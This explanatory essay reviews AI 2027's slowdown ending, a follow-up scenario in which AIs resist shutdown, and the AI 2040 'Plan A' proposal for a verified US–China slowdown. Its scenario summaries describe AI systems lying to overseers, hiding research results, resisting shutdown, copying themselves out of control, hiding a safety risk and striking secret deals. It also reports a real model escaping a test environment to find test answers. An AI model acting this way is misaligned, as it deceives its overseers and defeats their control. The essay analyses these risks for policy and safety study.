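After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory bank through which its half a million copies share their thoughts. The copies then have to message each other in English, which weaker models can read. This helps the safety team find lies that Agent-4 told earlier and use them to train a lie detector. The company also brings in several dozen vetted outside safety researchers, who increase the project's expertise fivefold and are less inclined to share the company's assumptions.

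The enlarged team isolates frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and asks each the same questions about its research. They all claim that the work is too complicated for humans and give explanations that make no sense. But the researchers know the subject and ask for details, and the versions contradict one another because they cannot coordinate their story. The team gradually works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, the problem of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Agent-4 had hidden the results so that it could use them to make Agent-5 share its goals. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that most people would have needed far less evidence.

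The slowdown produces the proof that the committee lacked when it voted. Agent-4 is just as guilty in the race ending, but there OpenBrain doesn't separate its copies or bring in outsiders to question them. This is a good argument for an official facing an ambiguous warning to slow down, because some evidence may become available only after the suspect system has lost some of its power. However, the interrogation succeeds because AI 2027 was written that way, and a more capable liar might have given consistent answers.

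OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which has to reason in English that its developers can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because much of its training is the same, but it cannot plot for long without someone noticing. Its research multiplier is 20, compared with Agent-4's 70. OpenBrain has spent October training a weaker model than the one it had in September, while DeepCent has been catching up.

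The President tries to protect the lead by concentrating American chips. In November he carries out one of August's contingency plans, using the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The other chief executives cooperate because they distrust OpenBrain's safety record and because they receive positions in the new organisation. The Oversight Committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

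Some of these people imagine taking over the world. A small group could train the AIs to appear to serve everyone but secretly obey the group, and later use them to run a coup or manipulate elections. Nobody tries, partly because each potential conspirator fears betrayal by allies or by the AIs. A secret loyalty is also harder to hide in a model whose reasoning people can read. The committee requires all its members to approve changes to the Spec and lets them see the records of one another's conversations with the models.

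By December OpenBrain's lead is gone, though it has five times as much compute as DeepCent. China expects to fall behind for good. It wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint international research project and an international inspectorate. The easiest agreement to verify would have both countries turn off their AI chips and let inspectors check. Both would probably hide some, but a hidden data centre with 5% of the previous compute could do research at only about 5% of the previous speed. Tamper-resistant monitors on the chips would let some work continue. Kokotajlo and colleagues see politics as the main obstacle. The two governments sign nothing because they don't want to look as if they are giving in and aren't convinced that the technology would detect cheating.

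Over the next two months, OpenBrain develops models that are aligned and more capable. By February 2028 its multiplier is 200, against 150 for DeepCent. The President asks the newest model, Safer-3, for strategic advice, and it sets out three options. America could hold back and let China overtake it, race hard enough to crush China, or make a deal that reduced the risk of war and left more time for caution. After consulting his advisers and the committee, the President chooses to race, a strategy known as "We win, they lose". The reasoning is that China may not go to war, and if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

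The committee voted to slow down because its members saw a danger in one model. Shutting that model down removed the danger but didn't change their view of China. In April OpenBrain builds Safer-4, which is superintelligent. Some people on the project beg for more time because AI systems wrote most of the tests meant to show it is safe. OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. The argument for continuing is much the same as in October, but this time it prevails without a 6–4 vote. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, though nobody could have known that for certain beforehand.

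The United States and China reach a settlement in July. China's superintelligence, DeepCent-2, is misaligned, but the Chinese government does not believe American warnings, and its own tests find nothing wrong. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 accepts, and the two AIs also write a decoy treaty that both countries would welcome. They will jointly design another Consensus-1, whose overriding duty is to enforce the agreement, and chips that can run nothing else. Safer-4 tells the White House about the whole bargain, but Beijing hears only about the decoy. Both governments sign the treaty, ending the arms race, and begin replacing their chips. In 2030 the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless coup, and a world government forms, called the United Nations but controlled by the United States.

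In America, the Oversight Committee holds the real power, although nobody elected it as a body. During the 2028 election it gives both major parties the same access to its AI, out of principle and because some members might otherwise expose the others. The opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and wins easily. Kokotajlo and colleagues find it plausible that a divided committee would eventually share its power with Congress and perhaps the public. They find it equally possible that some members would use a superintelligence to seize power permanently. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the group's later proposal, Scott Alexander describes the likely outcome of an uncontrolled intelligence explosion in AI 2027 as "oligarchy or extinction", which would make the hopeful ending the oligarchy.

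### What a pause costs

The slowdown uses up OpenBrain's lead in about two months. The figures for August 2027 roughly explain why. That is the last month before the vote for which the story gives both countries' research multipliers. DeepCent is two months behind and has a multiplier of 10. If it needs two months at that speed to reach OpenBrain's present position, the gap is 2 × 10 = 20 months of progress at the pace of humans working without AI.

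If OpenBrain stops completely, DeepCent closes the gap in two months. If OpenBrain instead cuts its multiplier from 25 to 5, DeepCent gains only 10 − 5 = 5 months of human progress each month and needs four months to catch up. At a multiplier of 8, OpenBrain's lead would last ten months. At 10, less than half its former pace, OpenBrain would match DeepCent's speed and keep its whole lead for as long as both speeds held. A project that has been moving faster than its rival can therefore slow down considerably without losing any of its lead.

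This calculation makes the large simplification that speeds are constant. DeepCent's multiplier rises to 150 by February, so a plan based on its August speed would overestimate how long OpenBrain could pause. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because "two months behind" could mean that DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months earlier. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 in June to 25 in August, so the gap would then be between 20 and 50 months of human progress, and a full stop might last as long as five months. Sabotage can lengthen the pause slightly. In December, American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on DeepCent slow it by about 25%, which would extend a two-month pause in the August example to about two months and three weeks.

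How useful the time is depends on how quickly the safety work goes. In the slowdown ending, two months are enough to expose Agent-4 and build a model whose reasoning people can follow. But OpenBrain does not have an aligned model until January, after the lead is gone. It can take the extra month because it has taken over its American competitors' chips. A government that planned only for the length of the lead might have had to choose between racing with Safer-1, which it knew to be misaligned, and falling behind.

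### Objections to the branch

Max Harms, who reviewed the scenario for MIRI but gave his own views, considers only the race ending realistic. He thinks the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". He expects plenty of warning signs, but ones ambiguous enough for people in power to learn to ignore. He also doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment as seriously as that ending requires. Both are used to leading people, and Harms expects them to conclude that the AI needs better oversight when it needs to be a different kind of mind. He does not hold this view firmly, since leaders with an engineering background might influence the two men. His prediction fits the scenario's October, when the fictional chief executive offers better oversight.

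Harms is also less hopeful about coordination. He expects that if one country stopped, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, people who wanted to go faster would take the models elsewhere. He thinks that only a global moratorium is likely to work and that it would be extremely hard to achieve.

Kokotajlo and colleagues concede much of this. They wrote the race ending first, and only that ending follows what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same branching point and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control. They say that this ending requires luck, rude awakenings and virtuous people winning power struggles, and that its technical assumptions are optimistic. The matching 6–4 votes are therefore not a forecast that the two outcomes are equally likely.

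Another objection is that Agent-4 would not submit to the committee. Harms points out that it would have read AI 2027 and would know it could be shut down. He expects it to copy itself out of the data centre and set up contingencies in case OpenBrain tried to turn it off. It might then campaign for legal rights, with help from countries willing to host it in return for its services.

AI 2027 argues that Agent-4 would probably do better to stay than to escape. People might eventually notice an escape, whereas an Agent-4 that kept OpenBrain's trust would get to design its successor. The scenario acknowledges that this could be wrong, because Agent-4 might find a successor hard to align, might suffer little if caught during a race, and could act more freely outside. The argument is convincing for early September but much less so for October, when the memo is in the newspaper and the committee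 is discussing a shutdown. The committee could try to lock the memory bank before Agent-4 learned of its decision, but Agent-4 runs the company's network security, so it would be difficult to prepare this secretly. This objection makes the slowdown less likely but doesn't affect the race ending, in which Agent-4 gets what it wants by behaving well. The AI Futures Project later wrote a scenario in which the AI does resist.

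Harms thinks the leaders in the slowdown ending are too sensible, but *Review: AI 2027*, a critical essay in Inference Magazine, objects that the leaders in both endings are too reckless. It argues that great powers fear anything that might upset nuclear deterrence, including a rival's belief that it is about to lose its deterrent. An American committee would therefore not be jubilant about a decisive advantage over China, and a President would not gamble that he could make a deal before a war turned nuclear. Both sides would want to verify each other's capabilities. The reviewer also expects limited compute to keep the research multipliers much lower at first, which would make a two-month lead less important, and thinks other countries would matter more than they do in the scenario.

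The reviewer recalls that Bertrand Russell, early in the nuclear age, proposed that the United States threaten or even start a war before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. The United States did not do so, which is some evidence that the President's gamble in February 2028 is unrealistic. It is weaker evidence against the realism of his refusal to pause in November 2027, since a government can reject a preventive war and still race to build better weapons. The refusal is also consistent with August, when the fictional officials worried about deterrence but still preferred a longer lead to a treaty. The small amount of argument seems least realistic. The President turns down a frightened rival's best offer after a single remark from the company that benefits, and no diplomat or general appears in the scene.

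The reviewer finds the scenario less frightening because things go wrong only when leaders behave irresponsibly, but admits finding it hard to say what a responsible leader should do. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not intend the slowdown ending to answer that question. They think voting to slow down is better than voting to race, but they reject many of the other choices in both endings. In July 2026 they published their own recommendation, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments act early enough to delay superintelligence by ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants the two countries to agree to a verified slowdown, and that Kokotajlo thinks this worth recommending even if the audience will probably not listen. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that it again expected the intelligence explosion in 2027.

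## Two later scenarios: AIs that resist shutdown and a US–China deal

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain switches Agent-4 off and Agent-4 does nothing to prevent it. Kokotajlo has since called this a flaw. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an AI Futures Project scenario whose author signs as Steven, is also set in 2027 but makes two main changes. Agent-4 resists shutdown, and OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which start the year only a month behind it. Steven also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent.

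### Four deaths and a new law

None of the three companies wants to slow down and fall behind the other two. They also compete for customers, because they need revenue and investment to pay for more chips. In May and June they release agents that can do much of the work of software engineers and other remote workers. Unemployment jumps and the public turns against AI.

Then a hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model Neuro-2 to update the software that dispenses its medicines. The model removes a safety check to make the program faster, and weeks later four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find from the logs that Neuro-2 had identified the risk of overdoses but had not reported it.

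NeuroMorph withdraws the model. The White House puts more federal staff into oversight posts at all three companies, and Congress passes a long-debated law. Companies must now give the weights of their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for national security tests, and the government will spend $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. Officials therefore have the legal right to examine the models months before the crisis over Agent-4, whereas in AI 2027 the President could only ask OpenBrain whether its models were obedient.

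A reader commenting on the scenario doubts that four deaths would have this effect. He thinks the story would leave the news within a day, and that it might take about 10,000 deaths to change policy, probably for the worse. In Steven's scenario, months of anger over lost jobs before the accident also contribute to the effect. But neither Steven nor the reader compares the case with real accidents, so both are guessing how large a shock it would take to change a government's policy.

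### The President's order

As in AI 2027, a whistleblower leaks the safety researchers' memo about Agent-4 in October. Some people in Washington dismiss the memo as science fiction. The President wants better evidence and orders a test in which Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, examine each other. The Department of Energy supervises the test. In a week, the two models run hundreds of tests that human researchers would have needed months to devise.

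Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 is more capable and casts enough suspicion on Elara-3 to leave human scientists unsure. Government experts combine their judgements in a report for the White House and selected committees of Congress, and the public gets a redacted version. The experts also conclude that if either model is misaligned, it could probably keep its goals through further training, so its developers would have to start again with a new model. This rules out the compromise OpenBrain's chief executive offered in AI 2027, which was to do more safety training while research continued.

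The President's advisers see the case for racing, since it might secure American leadership permanently, but neither country wins if Agent-4 is misaligned. The White House decides it cannot keep running a model that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy. Elara-3 may continue under strict controls.

The officials in this story state how much evidence is enough, which nobody on AI 2027's Oversight Committee does before its 6–4 vote. Competition made the companies rush their products out in the spring, but it also lets the President shut down one company's best model in October and still have another to work with. If OpenBrain had been as far ahead as it is in AI 2027, he would have given up much more by issuing the same order.

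Steven does not conclude that a close race is safe. He expects it to leave companies with less compute for alignment, although this makes little difference to his plot because OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its compute on alignment in AI 2027. He thinks the wider release of powerful models helps, because it alerts the public and the government. More companies could help or harm, since they make both an aligned and a misaligned model more likely. Elaris succeeds partly because Steven is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. He also assumed a more competent government from the start, and the President's good decision follows partly from that assumption. It is hard to say whether the hospital deaths or the extra companies would have led to the same decision without it.

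### A treaty under threat

Agent-4 resists the order, and copies of it survive outside American control. DeepCent also has a stolen copy, unknown to Washington, and has used it to improve its own model. Chinese leaders read the published test results and suspect that the United States condemned Agent-4 for refusing to serve American dominance. DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned, encourages this suspicion. The leaders eventually freeze their copy of Agent-4 too, in case it sabotages their project, but they do not accept the American finding. Evidence of misalignment that persuades one government may do little to bring about a joint slowdown if the other government distrusts whoever ran the tests.

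After the shutdown, the United States seriously considers a pause with China for the first time and funds research on how to verify one. But in November, American intelligence discovers that China has moved ahead. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which uses 20% of its enlarged supply for alignment and control. Because the United States has lost the lead, the government moves back toward racing, though more cautiously than before.

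More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using Agent-4 to avoid depending on the United States. Washington threatens them with trade restrictions and offers 15% of its AI compute to governments that let American inspectors search their large data centres. It also gives its closest allies limited votes on a new Oversight Committee. In December Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, demanding that America halt its intelligence explosion, and Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response.

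By then America has narrowly regained the lead, and its leaders are tempted to ignore the threats. Elara-3 talks them out of it by arguing that misaligned AIs are influencing the other side and, unlike human leaders, do not fear retaliation. The governments sign a treaty by the end of the year. For the first few months they shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute, which is easy to verify. Monitoring devices later allow the data centres to reopen, and by the end of 2028 a limit on the speed of AI development replaces the ban.

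The AIs have also made a private bargain over the resources of space. DeepCent's model gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 holds the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The White House knows about the bargain and accepts it, while the governments on the other side hear only about the treaty. Humanity survives but loses three-quarters of the resources it could have had. Steven was surprised by how closely this result resembles AI 2027's slowdown ending. He had tried two other endings and run into problems with both, and he acknowledges that the resemblance may reflect his own lack of imagination.

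Kokotajlo finds the upheaval and the treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things happen in his group's exercises. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or a world war might have followed. Steven thinks the treaty could plausibly collapse, and wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

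### Plan A as a recommendation

In Steven's scenario, governments agree only after one of them has lost control of an AI and others have threatened nuclear war. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal, the United States and China make their deal before AI research is fully automated, and it delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the proposal. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

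Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not expect governments to follow Plan A. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo recorded that month, gives their odds of Plan A or something like it as 5–20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that their individual estimates range from 3% to 15%. He adds that they see a roughly 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years, which is about 6% a year if the risk is constant. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at around 15% if the world adopts Plan A, but he prefers it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

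The decision point comes in 2028 or 2029, and the scenario lays out five options for a newly elected American president:

- Plan D, for "default" or "do nothing", lets the companies race through the intelligence explosion and puts AI in charge of more and more military and industrial work.
- Plan C adds modest regulation that uses up some of the American lead, but never more than the few months that would let China overtake.
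- Plan B does the same while sabotaging Chinese AI to gain time.
- Plan S shuts AI development down.
- Plan A slows it through a deal with China.

In the short companion scenarios for Plans D, C and B, the two countries negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States will not let China check American compliance. Willingness to accept Chinese inspectors is therefore one of the main differences between the president in Plan A and the presidents in the other scenarios.

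### What persuades each leader

In 2027 and 2028 of the scenario, AI disrupts more professions but still cannot do all of a programmer's work without people. The companies grow richer, workers feel the effects, and AI becomes the top issue of the 2028 election. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the government also experiences several "Mythos moments", a reference to the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed officials in 2026, and becomes convinced that events are getting out of hand. Analysts keep warning that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly.

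Kokotajlo gives several reasons why an American leader might want this even without believing that AI could escape human control. A president should worry that the head of an AI company could become more powerful than the government, and the head of the company should worry about the president. Neither can be sure of winning, so both might settle for an arrangement where nobody gets everything. Other countries might also start a war to stop America, fearing what it would do with superintelligence.

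China accepts the deal because it shares some of these fears and because it is losing, which makes an enforced tie attractive. Kokotajlo does not think Chinese leaders see things this way now. He thinks they probably pay little attention to loss of control and believe that time is on their side. An incident might change their minds about the danger. He mentions a real one, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Alternatively, they might realise that America's compute advantage will keep it ahead and that superintelligence will arrive before they can catch up.

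### The terms of the deal

The deal prohibits rapid intelligence explosions. AI companies may continue to improve their models, but only up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. They pause completely for about six months in 2029 to install monitoring equipment, and again in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. Large numbers of these expert AIs then work on alignment inside secure data centres. If the AIs haven't solved it, the pause can continue beyond 2040.

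Companies must also publish how they train their models and what is happening in their research data centres. They may keep the weights secret, and customers keep some privacy. The authors expect this openness to improve safety research and help other companies catch up, so that no single company or country has an overwhelming advantage. Other countries join through a body called the Consortium, but each government still regulates its own companies.

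The agreement also has to cover economic growth, because AI makes the economy grow so quickly that a difference in growth rates becomes a military threat. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the American economy would grow relative to China's by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰, or about nine, in ten years. The governments therefore cap growth at one doubling a year. Growth is still extraordinarily fast, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, while the rest live on a public dividend.

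Plan A lets private companies go on training and selling AI, but they lose their secrets and much of their lead, and it predicts that the leading ones will oppose the deal. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why the government doesn't take the companies over. It would have the legal means, and nationalisation would be an easy promise to make in an election dominated by anger at AI. The reader also doubts that a government which believed superintelligence was near would leave it in private hands. This is a gap in the scenario, since officials in AI 2027 consider nationalisation long before they consider a treaty. Kokotajlo wants to keep several companies because a monopoly would concentrate power, but a worried president might not share that priority.

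### Checking compliance

The two governments do not trust each other, so each has to be able to catch the other cheating. They begin with chips, because only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors from both countries make sure new chips go to licensed customers. To find existing chips, the governments look for giant data centres and trace the rest through sales records. This would locate 98.5% of them, by the scenario's estimate. The chips then move to licensed sites where each side can inspect the other's work.

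*Introducing Plan A* expects the monitoring technology to be ready in one or two years. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1–1% more. Friedman is less confident and points out that the project's own assessment lists core parts of this work as not started or not on track. The scenario still moves from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

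China could use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret project. The AI Futures Project worked through a case in which China hides one beneath a hydroelectric power station, and calculated the electricity and smuggled chips it would need. The group thinks the project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. It puts such a project's chance of success below 10% in this scenario, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader replies that China could gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the deal would have slowed America down. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

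Kokotajlo argues that a small hidden project wouldn't make a deal useless. If 1.5% of the world's chips could produce superintelligence in two years, then without a deal, open projects with almost all the others could do it much sooner, probably in a few months. Anyone worried about the hidden project should therefore worry even more about having no deal. If limited compute would hold the open projects back for years, it would hold back the hidden one too. This makes a secret project a weak reason to prefer racing, but it doesn't show that a slowdown could last indefinitely. Better chips and methods would eventually let a small project succeed, which is one reason the plan is for about a decade.

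Smuggling creates a more practical difficulty, because even if China wants to declare all its chips, it cannot prove that it has done so without knowing where the smuggled ones went. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce American export controls properly or repeal them.

### What would break it

Each year that a deal permits new data centres, its collapse becomes more dangerous. According to Epoch AI figures cited by 80,000 Hours, the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. At that pace, it would grow more than a hundredfold in four years. Kokotajlo suggests that if the countries were a year from superintelligence when they signed in 2029, they might be only a month away when the deal collapsed in 2033. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran collapsed after barely two years, although the American and Russian treaties on strategic weapons held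 for decades.

The proposed solution is "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal failed. Chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. America could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's home territory. The proposal recommends using both methods. Destroying the chips would badly damage both economies, so Kokotajlo expects governments to threaten it only over something they fear even more.

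But a government might decide that the economic damage would be too great. Luisa Rodriguez raised this objection when she interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, and he accepted it. He imagines a new American president who favours AI and believes that alignment research has succeeded. Other governments have doubts but think things will probably turn out well, so they don't destroy the chips, and America goes on to build superintelligence. If the safety case is wrong, everyone loses. Kokotajlo's greatest concern about the plan is that regulators will make bad decisions like this, but he thinks a few years of openness would still leave them better informed than a race would.

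*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on LessWrong, compares the plan with nuclear deterrence and identifies a further weakness. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but a dangerous AI project might be visible only to experts who disagree with one another. A government might also destroy the chips for unrelated reasons, such as its economy depending on them less than its rival's. Friedman adds that exposed data centres could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis. These objections seem strong because the plan relies most on the threat to destroy chips when trust between the two countries is lowest.

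Tom Davidson, another critic, would instead ban new data centres and allow better methods. If the deal then collapsed, companies would still have to spend years building the compute for a very fast intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own version. Nobody can uninvent a method, he argues, and a new one may break existing safety techniques. A safe method might also need ten times more compute than an unsafe one. He would consider switching to a complete shutdown if he were convinced that governments could maintain one for decades.

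### Whether the plan explains the change of mind

The scenario explains why an American president might want to do something about AI. Voters are angry, frightening incidents accumulate, and advisers say that acting alone is dangerous. But it does not explain why the president chooses Plan A over sabotage, modest regulation or a shutdown, which all respond to the same pressures. *Introducing Plan A* says that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably. Kokotajlo similarly told 80,000 Hours that readers should treat the main recommendations as advice and most other events as predictions of what would follow. The scenario therefore assumes that America offers the deal and predicts that China would accept it.

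Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy should not assume the political change the policy needs. Kokotajlo answers this sort of doubt by arguing that governments can change course faster than experts expect. The Trump administration opposed all kinds of AI regulation, then abruptly ordered a halt to the deployment of a Claude model because users might get around its safeguards. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies after Germany invaded in 1941. Players in his group's exercises also agree on radical shutdowns fairly often, though usually too late. These examples make a sudden reversal believable, but restraining one American company is far easier than admitting Chinese inspectors to every American AI company. The wartime alliance also formed after an enemy had attacked, whereas Plan A needs leaders to cooperate before a comparable disaster.

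The forecast about China is also open to dispute. The LessWrong critique puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in many other technologies, from batteries to industrial robots. China's leaders may not believe they are losing, so they may see no need for such an intrusive deal. One of Plan A's authors conceded in reply that this would seriously weaken the argument for Chinese interest, but said it would make the United States keener on a deal, since whichever side is behind has more reason to want one.

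Both governments would still have to want the deal at the same time. Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by offering it American research methods and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Kokotajlo himself guesses that America is less likely than China to want an agreement, because a country in the lead tends to think things are fine, as the President does in AI 2027's race ending. Inspections can verify compliance without making the deal worth keeping. Both governments would probably need to fear the technology more than they valued their relative positions, and Plan A assumes that fear on the American side.

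Friedman also doubts that a president could deliver what Plan A promises. Congress controls spending, courts protect private property, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. China is better at directing companies but much less suited to independent audits. He thinks the plan assumes each country has the other's strengths. He would start with narrower measures, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for particular dangers and limited inspections of civilian data centres, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility. A real government seems more likely to adopt this approach, but it may be too slow if the authors are right that superintelligence could arrive by 2030.

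### Other objections

Even if both leaders signed the deal, they would have no procedure for settling disagreements about which research is safe. The LessWrong critic objects that the two sides could only argue, bargain and threaten to destroy each other's chips, and asks whether the plan is to hold regular Cuban Missile Crises. The Plan A team debated how much structure to include. The member who replied to the critic would welcome a better design, but thinks that openness and the threat of destruction would still improve on the present situation. That may be true for the world as a whole, but officials would probably want to know the rules before exposing their economy to a rival.

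The critique also warns that inspections could make mass surveillance easy, since governments would have physical access to the data centres through which most business and private life might pass. Under the plan, the equivalent of only 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips worldwide could run services guaranteed to keep no record of what users type, compared with 100 billion for services without that guarantee. The plan also bans further advanced models with published weights, which people could otherwise run privately. The author who replied said that surveillance would be worse in a race, and that Plan A would still work reasonably well without that ban and with much more private use.

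*Plan A by AI 2040*, a more favourable review, raises many small doubts but largely endorses the advice and finds its broad outline close to what fairly competent governments would do. A commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, wondered who such scenarios are for, since much of the material seemed too strange to persuade a policymaker.

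Richard Ngo criticized the plan, arguing that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry with China. Kokotajlo now agrees that the plan too readily assumed America could regulate only if China did the same. Many Americans already want regulation regardless of what other countries do. Kokotajlo wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. China would have more reason to believe the offer if the United States had already accepted some of the burdens of regulation. Starting at home would also save time, which matters because the scenario's international deal begins only in 2029, while Kokotajlo's median forecast has AI research fully automated by the end of 2028.

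As a first step, he tentatively suggests requiring leading companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. Research and training may now take about half. He guesses that this rule would slow AI progress by 25–50% and be fairly easy to enforce. China might catch up a little, but he expects Chinese companies to slow down too, because they copy so much from American ones.

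## Essays and game theory on preparing for the choice

Kokotajlo worries that Plan A's deal would begin too late, after AI systems have taken over AI research. Other writers address the timing problem without depicting a vote or a treaty. They ask what a government could prepare beforehand and when restraint would make sense for a country with a rival.

### Too little time to decide

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate what it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year, after allowing for partly duplicated work and for each advance tending to be harder than the last. In their conservative case, AI research effort catches up with human effort and then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in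 a decade. That far exceeds the requirement, even when they raise it to 10,000-fold to allow for slow physical experiments.

That case leaves out the feedback loop in which AI improves its own software, though they give such a loop roughly even odds. However, their allowance for experiments is only an assumption, and a million AI researchers would not make a drug trial finish sooner. They expect mathematics, computer science and simulation to speed up far more than medicine or particle physics. This unevenness could be difficult for a government, since hacking tools might improve within weeks while the laws and treaties meant to contain them took years.

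To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the past century's technology arriving on its real dates, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also cite Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis and later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

In their March 2025 essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that very few important decision-makers had noticed the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They blamed this partly on gradual progress. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, no single release persuades everyone that something serious is happening. So they suggested agreeing in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the labour of machine-learning researchers.

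An agreed threshold would make it harder for officials to keep postponing the question, but this one would be difficult to measure. Anthropic's 26% counts work that Claude led and OpenAI's 46% counts delegated tasks, and neither is a share of all research labour. Both figures also come from companies with an interest in how the government reacts. Officials would need to agree on a measure, and choose someone outside the companies to take it, well before the number approached 50%.

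A single threshold may also be too crude. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report, recommends tying security measures to what a model has demonstrably done, even if hardly anyone uses it yet, and employment policy to visible changes in wages and jobs. In AI 2027, the first rule could have prompted action in January, when OpenBrain's safety team found that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped.

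MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that officials have the skills and tools they would need. Hiring rules often exclude able applicants who lack formal qualifications, and government salaries are too low to attract many specialists. At the time of the essay, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models. The essay recommends fixing procurement and confidentiality rules now and training staff early, so that they don't have to learn to use an AI adviser during a crisis.

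Good advice might still fail to reach the decision-maker. Leaders already choose advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology, and they could prefer an AI that agrees with them for the same reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide beforehand how AI advisers should behave, including what a model should do if the President gives an order that may conflict with the Constitution. This would help only if the developer could make the model follow those rules, which OpenBrain could not do with Agent-4.

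### What cannot wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why some of this preparation has to happen before superintelligence arrives. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could object that most of it is pointless, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over anyway and people can ask an aligned one to solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument, and would not spend much effort today searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find faster.

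Some dangers arrive before the AI that could deal with them. A group of people might use a moderately capable AI to seize a country or a company, and then nobody else could ask a superintelligence to undo it. Institutions and treaties take years to build. Politicians also serve terms of several years, so those in office when an intelligence explosion begins will probably still be there when it ends. If they know nothing about AI at the start, they will have little time to learn.

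Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each agreed to leave the loser 20% of the power and resources that superintelligence brings. Both might prefer this guarantee to a 20% chance of getting everything, since the first fifth of an enormous gain is worth much more to a country than the last. Once one country had won, it would have no reason to offer the deal. AI researchers face a similar deadline. They could refuse as a group to work for a reckless company or government, but the threat would no longer be effective once AI could do their jobs.

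This makes it risky to wait for conclusive evidence of automated AI research. By then, officials might have lost the chance of a deal and the help of researchers who could still refuse to work. But early promises may be hard to keep, because a president who agrees to share the gains commits successors who may have a large lead and no wish to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make such commitments credible, and they hope AI could help enforce them.

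### Three ways to slow down

MacAskill and Moorhouse favour slowing an intelligence explosion if possible, to give institutions more time to respond, but they do not propose a simple order to stop. One of their routes is for the leading country and its allies to build a large lead and use it to go carefully during the fastest period. The leader would promise to share power and benefits with its rivals afterwards, to keep them from panicking.

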